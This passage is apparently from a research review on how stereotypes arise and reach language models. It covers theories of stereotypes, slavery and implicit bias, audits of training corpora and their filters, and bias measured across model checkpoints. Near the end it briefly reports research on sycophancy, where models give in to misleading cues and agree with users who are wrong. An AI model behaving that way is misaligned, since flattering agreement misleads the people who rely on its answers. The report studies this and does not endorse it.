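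Supporters of the rival agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model object that the stereotype content model fixed its dimensions and groups in advance. When they let people sort groups spontaneously, socioeconomic power and ideology stood out instead. Perceived warmth depended on these two dimensions and was lowest for groups with very much or very little power. The two models would give different forecasts for a group that competes with nobody but holds unpopular beliefs. The stereotype content model gives no reason to expect people to see such a group as cold, while the ABC model treats beliefs as a main basis for how people judge it.

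Social role theory instead traces stereotypes to what people see a group doing. If most of the nurses and carers people meet or watch on television are women, they come to think of women as caring. The theory has the advantage of predicting change as well as persistence, because the stereotype should change when the group moves into different jobs. Garg and colleagues found a link between women's share of an occupation and its score in books, which supports the theory, as does the reversal in Japanese writing about women and work around 1945. The theory doesn't explain why jobs held equally by men and women still leaned towards men in the American text, or why words about women's appearance showed no trend there.

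The theory also explains little about groups that aren't defined by a job. Blind, mute, scarred and short people are among the 13 groups whose traits barely changed. In a project described by Kellogg Insight, which covered 72 groups over 115 years, stereotypes about bodies also changed less than those about race, age or sexuality. Charlesworth and her co-authors suspect this is because novels, newspapers and magazines all describe fat or disabled people in the same way, so readers meet no competing description. Descriptions also changed more for groups that writers mentioned more often, particularly in their wording.

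### Categories that outlast opinions

A stereotype might also survive through official categories. Once a census office, hospital or court has adopted a category, later staff have good reason to keep it so that they can compare new figures with old ones. Researchers then sort people the same way because the data come in that form. None of them has to hold the original prejudice. Labelling is the first component of stigma in Link and Phelan's definition, and an official label can be particularly durable.

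The 58-group lists show some evidence of this. "Antisocial" was not a top-ten trait for any group in 1900, but by 2000 it was for 11, including people with schizophrenia, drug users, smokers and people with herpes or HIV. Psychiatrists use the word in diagnosis, so clinical writing about these groups is a likely source. Part of the rise could come from the growing share of scientific books in the Google collection. Those books would still add clinical vocabulary to a model's training data, whatever the public thought of these groups.

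*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) shows how a judgement in a record can influence a language model. Nine leading models were given descriptions of patients, some with stigmatising language in the medical notes and some with neutral wording. With the stigmatising notes, every model shifted towards less intensive treatment. This supports only part of the classification account, namely that a loaded phrase left in a file can affect a later decision. The experiment did not test whether an official category would have the same effect without such a phrase.

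### Slavery in 1860 and bias today

If inequality keeps producing prejudice, places with a more unequal past should be more prejudiced now. *Historical roots of implicit bias in slavery* (Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi, 2019) tested this by comparing the number of people enslaved in each county, as recorded in the 1860 census, with results from more than 2.5 million people who took the Implicit Association Test online between 2002 and 2016. A higher score on this version of the test means that someone is faster at pairing pleasant words with White faces than with Black faces.

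White residents scored higher where slavery had been more common, with a correlation of 0.37 across 1,443 counties and 0.64 across states. Black residents showed the reverse pattern (−0.16 and −0.59). The share of people enslaved in 1860 was unrelated to bias about body weight and only inconsistently related to gender bias, so the result doesn't reflect prejudice in general.

The effect is small in absolute terms. The difference between a county with no enslaved people and one where everyone was enslaved would be 0.04 points on the test, about the same as the present difference between San Francisco and Lexington, Kentucky. Slavery may help explain why the bias is stronger in some counties, but not why White residents favoured White faces in every county.

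Payne and colleagues suggest that present-day inequality links past slavery to current bias. Where slavery was common, Black residents now make up more of the poor and have less chance of moving up economically, and these two measures statistically accounted for part of the association. Dolan (2026), in *Historical slavery predicts modern mortality gaps between Black and White Americans*, reports a similar pattern for deaths. *The Great Migration and Implicit Bias in the Northern United States* extends the work to the North, where White residents show more bias today in areas that had larger Black populations during the migration.

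The evidence is correlational, and the people who took the test were younger and better educated than the public. The counties with the most enslaved people in 1860 also tended to have the largest Black populations afterwards, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.96 depending on the year. When Payne and colleagues put both figures into one model, slavery was the better predictor with population data from 1970 onwards, but the Black population was the better predictor with data from 1920 to 1940. Because the two measures are so strongly correlated, the data can't firmly establish which one matters.

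Critics also dispute what the test measures, though the correlation with slavery holds whichever side is right. Payne and colleagues treat implicit bias as a property of places, which cue the same associations in whoever lives there. Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that it is more likely an ordinary trait of individuals, measured badly, and that averaging over a county removes the noise. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, reply that this amounts to their own position.

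Two failed predictions are more damaging. Primbs, Wienk and colleagues (2024), in *Legacies of Hate*, expected more bias in counties that had Ku Klux Klan chapters in the 1920s but found slightly less, although those counties have more white supremacist activity today. They now suggest that reminders of oppression can make people think better of its victims. Primbs and Calanchini (2025), in *On Native American Boarding Schools, Racial Bias, and Perceptions of Americanness*, expected more prejudice against Native Americans in counties where the government had forced their children into boarding schools, but again found less.

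The boarding school result depended on how the analysis treated neighbouring counties, which resemble each other and so aren't fully separate pieces of evidence. Before Primbs and Calanchini allowed for this, some of their models showed more prejudice in the boarding school counties, but afterwards they showed less. Payne and colleagues' main models grouped counties by state, which only partly deals with this problem.

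We therefore can't reliably infer from a past injustice whether local people are more or less prejudiced now. The effect may depend on whether the injustice left visible inequality, as slavery did, or is mainly something people remember and condemn. Applying these findings to language models is harder still, because their training text mixes writing from many places. These studies can suggest why people keep writing stereotypes, but they can't show how much of that writing reaches a model.

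### What each account predicts

The four explanations give different conditions for a bias to last, fade or move:

| Account | Lasts while | Fades when | Moves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma as a tool | A powerful group gains from it | The gain or the power ends | The old target becomes unacceptable |
| Stereotype content model | Status and rivalry stay the same | The group gains status or stops seeming a rival | Another group becomes the rival |
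| Social role theory | The group keeps the same jobs | Its jobs change | Another group takes over the jobs |
| Official classification | Institutions keep the category | They drop or redraw it | They apply the old category to new people |

Social role theory and the tool account differ most usefully on a group whose jobs have changed but whose power has not. Suppose women become the majority in a profession that men still run. Social role theory predicts that text will link women with the profession and the skills it needs. The tool account predicts that writers will find a new way to portray women as less suited to lead. Both could happen in the same corpus, so a forecaster should test the link to the job separately from the link to seniority.

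Evidence from books suggests that stereotypes about bodies and disabilities persist, often in the same words. It suggests that stereotypes about Black people keep a steady tone while the words change, so a forecast should predict the tone but not the specific adjectives. Predictions that a bias will move to a new group have the least support. The classification account is the most practical guide for making them, because a new diagnosis or legal status can be dated, and developers can start testing how a model describes people with that diagnosis or status as soon as institutions begin using it.

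## Which texts reach a model: audits of web and archive collections

Books and surveys can show how people described a group, but a model learns only from the text in its training corpus. Before a page gets there, someone has to write it, publish it, keep a copy and, if it is on paper, scan it. Then a program has to collect the text, and it has to pass the developers' filters. Text drops out at every stage, and some people's writing drops out much more often than others'.

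### Writing, printing and keeping

The earliest losses are hard to measure because they left no written record. In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (July 2026), Polay, Farr and Jack explain that much of what was written never reached print, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most scanned handwriting has no machine-readable transcript. They were criticising talkie, a vintage model trained only on English text published before 1931. They argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate its corpus, although they can't check this because talkie's makers have not released the training data.

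The colonial Caribbean newspapers described earlier seldom even mentioned non-white women, and non-white women who wrote for them were presumably rarer still.

Polay and colleagues point out that archives preserve the records that people in power chose to keep, so a gap is itself evidence. A historian who finds no letters from the enslaved people on an estate learns something about the estate, and can look for traces of those people in its ledgers. Pre-training includes no such step, and nothing in the process indicates that words are missing. Even for a historian, a gap mainly shows who went unrecorded and can't show what they would have written.

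Present-day writing is also unrepresentative. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who produces the news, books and encyclopedia articles that developers usually treat as good training text. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are American presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria, the only woman.

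### A million scanned books

Scanned book collections include only the printed works that particular libraries own. For example, *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset assembled from Harvard Library volumes that Google digitised. The public release contains 983,004 volumes and about 242 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). English makes up 44% of the text, German 17% and French 14%.

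About 60% of the volumes in the scanned collection date from 1820 to 1920. This figure understates the collection's age because another 32% of the volumes have no usable date. Among dated volumes, the share is 89%. Much of the text therefore comes from the period when American books linked Asian surnames with words like "barbaric" and "monstrous".

Some models now learn from these books. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) names three: the vintage models talkie and TypewriterLM, and K2-V2, a modern reasoning model whose developers used the books as examples of long documents. In most modern models, however, old books could only be a small part of the corpus. Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), and the whole Harvard collection would be less than 2%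 of that. If an ordinary chatbot repeats a nineteenth-century stereotype, recent writing that repeats it is a more likely source than old books, though old books could matter more for subjects that the web rarely covers.

How developers prepare the books also affects what a model gets from them. Many pipelines built for web pages keep only English text, which would discard half of the Harvard collection. Lowry-Duda and colleagues therefore label the language of each paragraph and mark duplicates instead of deleting them, so developers can decide what to leave out.

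Catalogue dates can misstate when a text was published. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep text from after 1913 out of TypewriterLM, yet the model could answer a question about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They found that catalogues can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals had passed the filter. They warn that more recent social values could have leaked in too, which would be harder to detect than facts. Someone who forecasts bias from a corpus's stated dates could therefore misjudge when its texts were written, as well as who wrote them.

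### Why free text is old text

Copyright is the main reason that the books in public collections are so old. In the United States it typically lasts 95 years, as the Associated Press noted in *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025). A developer who wants books that are out of copyright can therefore use almost any book from 1900 but very few from 1970. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, explained its 1930 cutoff as the most recent date with "almost zero legal headaches". Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 volumes that developers once used for training, is no longer available because it included copyrighted works.

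Copyright law varies by country. HathiTrust, a digital library of scans from many institutions, offers researchers in the United States at least 5.4 terabytes of public-domain text but researchers elsewhere only 3.4 terabytes, according to its *Requesting and Using Research Datasets*. The smaller set contains only works in the public domain everywhere. Developers in different countries could therefore obey the law and still train on different parts of the same library.

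Other public-domain collections add some variety. Common Corpus holds 2 to 3 million books and newspapers in several languages, according to *Massively More Training Text*. TypewriterLM's corpus includes British parliamentary debates, scientific papers and the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The trials record the speech of people who would never have published a book, although only as answers given in court. The trials make up 0.07% of that corpus, while the Harvard books make up 97.7%.

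### Does a model of the published record have to represent everyone?

The makers of these collections do not claim that they represent the whole past. Luo and colleagues describe their corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, and say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that nobody chose the Harvard books to give a balanced view of any topic. One possible reply to the historians is that a model of the published record can be useful for studying what people published, just as a newspaper archive is useful even though most people never wrote for a newspaper.

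That reply seems right about the training but doesn't settle how developers should present the model. Talkie's tagline describes it as "an LM from 1930", and Polay and colleagues object that a casual user has no reason to read its answers as the views of a white elite. Their criticism is stronger against an unlabeled chat window than against a model used by researchers who know what it was trained on.

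An unrepresentative corpus isn't necessarily a problem for forecasting bias. If a model is trained on elite print, elite print is the right place to look for what the model will repeat.

### What a web crawl collects

Most training text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a dataset made from Common Crawl pages collected in April 2019. Google's patent website contributed the most text, and Wikipedia and news sites also ranked high.

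About 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a website written in Lagos may be hosted on an American server.

C4 is also mostly recent. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of its pages dated from 2011 to 2019, based on when the Internet Archive first recorded each address. This method ignores when the text was written, so a Victorian novel posted online in 2015 would count as text from 2015.

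Free books and web pages leave a gap in the middle of the twentieth century, because most books from those decades are still in copyright and the web did not yet exist. The gap covers the 1960s and 1970s, when descriptions of women in American books changed fastest, so free text contains much more from before and long after that change than from the decades when it happened. A model can still learn about the change from later writing, and companies that license newer books will have less of a gap.

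Outside English, the first problem is a shortage of text. The multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). That is 4.5 million English tokens for each Javanese one, although Javanese has tens of millions of speakers.

Sorting pages by language loses more text. FineWeb2, a newer corpus, uses an automatic classifier to sort pages into more than a thousand languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), which audits the Slovak portion, notes that such classifiers have long had trouble telling Slovak from Czech, and argues that people who know the language must do the checks. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus whose quality filter compares short strings of letters with those in Wikipedia. The filter gives lower scores to news articles with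 many Somali names. The corpus also leaves out Maay Maay, another variety spoken in Somalia, and contains only standard Somali.

### Early audits of filters

Much of the web is advertising, code or pornography, so developers filter it. C4's developers deleted any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Other people had compiled the list to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of deleted pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

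The list also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English.

Other developers filtered by "quality", training a program to recognise text that resembles a trusted sample. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter's trusted sample was Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

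Some of this came from subject and style. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. High scores did not match other measures of quality, such as ratings of factual accuracy or literary prizes. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is general-purpose, because every filter depends on someone's judgment of what good writing is.

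### What recent audits add

Later corpora have the same shortage. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the dialect classifier from the C4 audit to measure African American Language, their term for the variety, in 12 open corpora. It made up about 0.12% of documents in Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. These figures don't measure how much of the text is by Black authors, many of whom write standard English online.

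The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers of African American English read a sample of the C4 texts that the classifier had labeled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The earlier finding that the word list removed 42% of African American English has the same weakness, since some of those pages were probably not in the dialect.

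Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in the dialect than text in White Mainstream English. But they chose the test documents using a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range actually contained the dialect. Some of the filters may have been removing lists of names instead. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia in their trusted sample, so a Wikipedia-based filter is not always more likely to remove the dialect.

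The word list also explains only a small part of the shortage. Before C4's developers applied the list, 0.11% of documents counted as African American Language, and afterwards 0.07% did, so dropping the list would still leave the dialect rare.

Filters also change who appears in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected mentions of people from Common Crawl pages and matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people. About two-thirds of the mentions were of Western men, and only 21% were of women. The database itself contains more men and more Westerners, which inflates that imbalance. It matters less when comparing how much each filter removed:

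| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans in Western countries. The C4 word list and the profanity classifier removed mentions of women more often, partly because they removed pages about pornography. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often, the opposite of what one might predict from knowing only that men write most of Wikipedia.

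A high quality score is also a poor guide to whether a sentence is hostile. The Wikipedia-based filter kept at least 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The harm filters also overlapped little with one another. One classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. The hate-speech list often matched the word "slave", which appears in histories of slavery as well as in insults, so a filter of this kind can remove accounts of past racism as well as racist text.

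Audits can cover only the corpora that developers publish. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not describe any filtering of harmful text. When a model's corpus is unpublished, anyone forecasting its biases has to assume that the corpus resembles the public ones.

### Hostile text and missing text

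A corpus can contain hostile text about a group or little text written by it, and C4 has both problems. Among words near "Jewish" that carried positive or negative sentiment, 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in articles from *The New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. The dialect counts illustrate the second problem by showing how little text a corpus may contain in a group's own variety of English.

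Removing hostile text can make the shortage worse. The C4 word list, for example, includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, so filtering with it deletes their own conversations as well as attacks on them. Adding text can also go wrong if developers choose it by its surface features, because it can give a model more caricatures of a dialect to learn from. Among C4 texts with features of African American Language, the native speakers judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts with these features reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no better than chance, so that figure is only a rough guide.

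Trhlik and colleagues tested separate remedies on a small corpus in which words for men were twice as common as words for women. In one version, they deleted the toxic sentences. In another, they added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender swapped. Both changes lowered the model's bias scores, but the swapped copies only balance how often the corpus mentions men and women, and add no new writing by women.

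Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American Language in choosing the sources of training text, and warn that collecting their words without consent could harm their privacy. Few transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect are online for a crawler to find. This limits their inclusion more than filtering does, since most of the 16 filters gave such transcripts higher scores than tweets or song lyrics.

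## Following bias through training runs

Word counts show only what a model could learn from a corpus, so researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out what it learns and when. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this much easier by releasing Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on public text in the same order. Yahia and colleagues have since tested for social bias in over 780 checkpoints from Pythia and other open model families, such as OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

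### Scoring a choice between two sentences

Their main measure doesn't involve asking the model anything. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. One example is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each successive word. Longer sentences get lower probabilities, so Yahia and colleagues take the logarithm and divide it by the sentence's length in bytes (roughly, characters). The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence comes out ahead:

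$$r(x) = \frac{\log P(x)}{\text{length of } x} \qquad\qquad \text{bias score} = \frac{\text{number of pairs where } r(\text{stereotyped}) > r(\text{opposite})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

In principle, a model with no overall leaning scores 50%. The score doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a model that slightly preferred every stereotype would score 100%.

The pairs come from two collections. The revised English version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs about race, gender, religion, disability and other characteristics. The part of StereoSet that Yahia and colleagues used has 2,106 pairs about race, profession, gender and religion.

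### A preference that appears early

Pre-training OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took 1.9 million steps. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 55% by step 10,000 and 58% by step 130,000, and it was 60% at the end of pre-training. Yahia and colleagues therefore conclude that the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. The other models they followed also acquired bias early.

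Language skill improved over the same period. Across checkpoints, OLMo 2 1B's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, correlated with its overall CrowS-Pairs score at 0.89 or higher. This is weak evidence of a link between language skill and bias, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

For each pair, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to calculate how much more strongly the group was associated in the corpus with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. For the example above, this is the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" minus the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent", where words count as occurring together if they appear within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in pairs with larger differences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

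There was no such correlation before training. From step 2,000, it was statistically significant on both collections in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. For OLMo 2 1B, step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through pre-training. The correlation rose sharply early and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training.

At step 2,000, OLMo 2 1B's overall CrowS-Pairs score was 48%, barely above its starting point. The model had begun to follow the corpus on individual pairs before its average showed any leaning towards stereotypes, so someone monitoring only the average would have missed the change.

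But co-occurrence may not explain every preference. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on sentences built from words with nearly equal PMI for "he" and "she", such as "We appreciate that he's here", each paired with a version using the other pronoun. A model counted as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs.

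Belem and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't come only from gender-related words. But PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is overall. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in a corpus, a word with equal PMI for both will still appear near "he" twice as often, and a model that predicted such text accurately would fail the 1.65 test. Part of the bias they found may therefore reflect the greater frequency of "he" in the training text, which is also a historical pattern.

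### Faults in the benchmarks

Breaking down the CrowS-Pairs score by type of bias exposes some problems with the test itself. These are the scores for OLMo 2 1B:

| Type of bias | Pairs | Untrained | After pre-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 508 | 53% | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| Gender | 320 | 57% | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38% | 53% | 53% | 58% |
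| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47% | 71% | 69% | 71% |
| Religion | 111 | 21% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28% | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Age | 91 | 34% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Disability | 65 | 52% | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| All pairs (including 11 others) | 1,677 | 46% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An untrained model has not been trained on any text, yet it gave a higher score to the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs. This is probably because the names of the groups differ in length. Many CrowS-Pairs items change only the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so dividing a sentence's log-probability by its length in characters favours the sentence with more characters per token. "Christian" is longer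 than "Muslim" or "Jewish", so if each is a single token, the sentence about Christians will tend to score higher.

This means that 50% isn't a reliable neutral point. The religion score rose by 22 points during pre-training, about as much as the disability score, yet it ended at 43%, which looks like a slight preference against stereotypes. The direction of the religion bias also seems to depend on the test. Across the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues used to compare data recipes, religion averaged 44% on CrowS-Pairs and 64% on StereoSet.

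Some items are also questionable as measures of prejudice. One StereoSet item treats "The chess player was asian" as the stereotype and the same sentence with "Hispanic" as its opposite. A model could assign a higher probability to the first because its training text contains more about Asian chess players, without having learned any belief about either group.

### Different seeds and data recipes

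Developers start each training run from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial values and the order in which it reads the text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 49% to 53%, but their physical appearance scores ranged from 46% to 65%.

That gap amounts to 14 of the 72 pairs. If each model had settled every pair by tossing a coin that favoured the stereotype 57% of the time, which was the average score, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The actual figure was 5.9, so the scores could have varied this much even if the ten models had learned the same things about appearance. The models agreed more closely on the 320 gender pairs, where the standard deviation was 1.3 points, less than half of what coin tosses would give.

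The 25 data recipes allow a more direct test of what the corpus contributes. These models all have the same design and the same training budget, but their text comes from different sources, filters and mixtures. Some of the changes had these effects:

| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Remove Flan (instruction examples) from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
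| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by quality | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by quality | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational content | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

Removing Reddit had mixed effects on bias scores, although a clear fall would be expected if Reddit were a major source of prejudice. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions. Quality filtering raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for another. The effect of mixing corpora was also hard to predict. A model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma 1.7 scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than a model trained on either corpus alone.

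Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a filter or source depends on the corpus and the type of bias. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, though, because they tested each recipe with only one seed. Judging by the ten Pythia models, two runs on the same data would typically differ by one or two points on CrowS-Pairs. By that standard, removing Reddit or Flan had no detectable effect on the overall score. The only changes in the table that are clearly larger than this are the 3.7-point rise from filtering Falcon+CC and the 7.2-point fall from keeping educational text.

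The fall with educational text was also consistent. Yahia and colleagues tested four versions of DCLM-Baseline filtered for educational content, and all four scored lower than the unfiltered corpus on both benchmarks. The filter may have removed stereotyped writing, but it may also have removed so much everyday language that the models were less sure about sentences of this kind, which would also move scores towards 50%.

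### Rewriting the text

Swapping one source for another changes many things at once. Biderman and colleagues made a narrower change in an early experiment with Pythia. Starting from a late checkpoint, they repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a benchmark of gender bias. Nothing else about the training changed, so the pronouns must have caused the lower scores.

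A model may acquire most of its bias in the first 7% of pre-training, as in OLMo 2, but the Pythia experiment shows that different text in the last 7% can still change it. Bias in OLMo 2 may have plateaued after its early rise because the mixture of text stayed much the same. Even so, 7% of Pythia's training was about 21 billion tokens, which is a lot of text to rewrite.

Trhlik and colleagues retrained small models from scratch. Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences made their corpus about 59% larger, so the drop in bias could have come from repetition rather than from balancing men and women. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Its language performance fell as much as the gender-swapped model's, but its bias score fell only slightly, so most of the drop in bias came from the balancing.

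Both experiments changed pronouns or gendered words everywhere, not only in stereotyped sentences. They show that the gender of words in the corpus affects a model's preferences, but they can't show that a particular association, such as the one between "nurse" and "she", comes from the sentences that contain it. A more precise test would rewrite only the sentences about nurses.

### Inside the model after post-training

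Yahia and colleagues also used causal tracing to look for where in a model the preference for a stereotype arises. They gave the model a pair of sentences and recorded its internal values. Then they added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference. They restored the original values at one layer and one word position at a time, and measured how much of the lost preference returned. If most of it returns, that layer and position carry information the preference depends on.

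They did this for three small models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, before and after post-training. The positions that mattered hardly changed. They also copied internal values between the two versions of each model, in both directions. Values copied at the word for the group in the first layer restored the preference almost exactly as well as the model's own. The strength of the preferences changed more, but in no consistent direction. For example, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. In all three models, the preference for stereotypes was strongest for gender, then profession, then race, both before and after post-training.

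This stability isn't very surprising, since post-training barely changed the models' internal numbers. For OLMo 2, the matrices of these numbers before and after post-training had a median cosine similarity of 0.995. Such a small change can still greatly affect what a model writes.

The tracing also shows that the scores measure more than attitudes to groups. In OLMo 2 before post-training, adding noise to the word for the group removed only about 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes. Some of the remaining 60% may be there because the noise didn't hide the group completely, or because other words in the sentence indicate it. But some probably comes from the stereotyped word being more common or fitting the sentence better, whichever group the sentence describes.

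Researchers can also look for concepts inside a model. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once. The number of units that responded selectively to concepts such as marriage, class or gender grew from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. They had no comparison model trained on other books, so it isn't clear which of these associations come from the novels and which from English in general.

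### Swapping the post-training data

If pre-training determines a model's biases, two models with different pre-training should keep different biases even after the same post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by training two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Stereotyping was one of the 32, but most had nothing to do with social groups.

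The resulting models resembled others with the same pre-training more than others with the same instruction data. On a common measure of how well a grouping fits, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, so both groupings were loose. OLMo and T5 also have different designs, so the pre-training text may not explain the whole difference. Models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

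One result from Itzhak and colleagues suggests that testing a model before post-training can miss biases. Both pre-trained models scored close to zero on a test of whether believable conclusions affect judgements of valid arguments. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50, and most of the models kept their direction when the researchers swapped the instruction data. Pre-training seems to have set the direction of a bias that became visible only after instruction training.

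Post-training matters more for some other biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how models give in to misleading cues in a prompt, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The internal signal for this was three to five times as strong in post-trained models as in the models they came from. The evidence comes from a single model family, Qwen2.5, but the contrast makes sense because web text contains many statements about women and immigrants and few examples of an assistant deciding whether to agree with a user.

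Qwen2.5 also shows that the two stages are not always fully separate. Its developers used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training text and write some of it. So when Yahia and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 before and after post-training, the "before" model had already learned from post-trained models.

### Sentence scores and written answers

Yahia and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and did their causal tracing only on models of 1 to 1.5 billion. Larger models may behave differently. Repeating the work on them would require their checkpoints and training text, which companies seldom release for commercial models.

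The bigger limitation for forecasting is that chat users never see sentence probabilities. A model can assign a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite and still never write it, and chat models often give polite answers about groups they treat less well in covert tests. Yahia and colleagues also used BBQ, a multiple-choice test that requires the model to choose an answer. But the 1B and 7B models tended to pick particular letters whatever the question, which probably pushed their bias scores towards zero.

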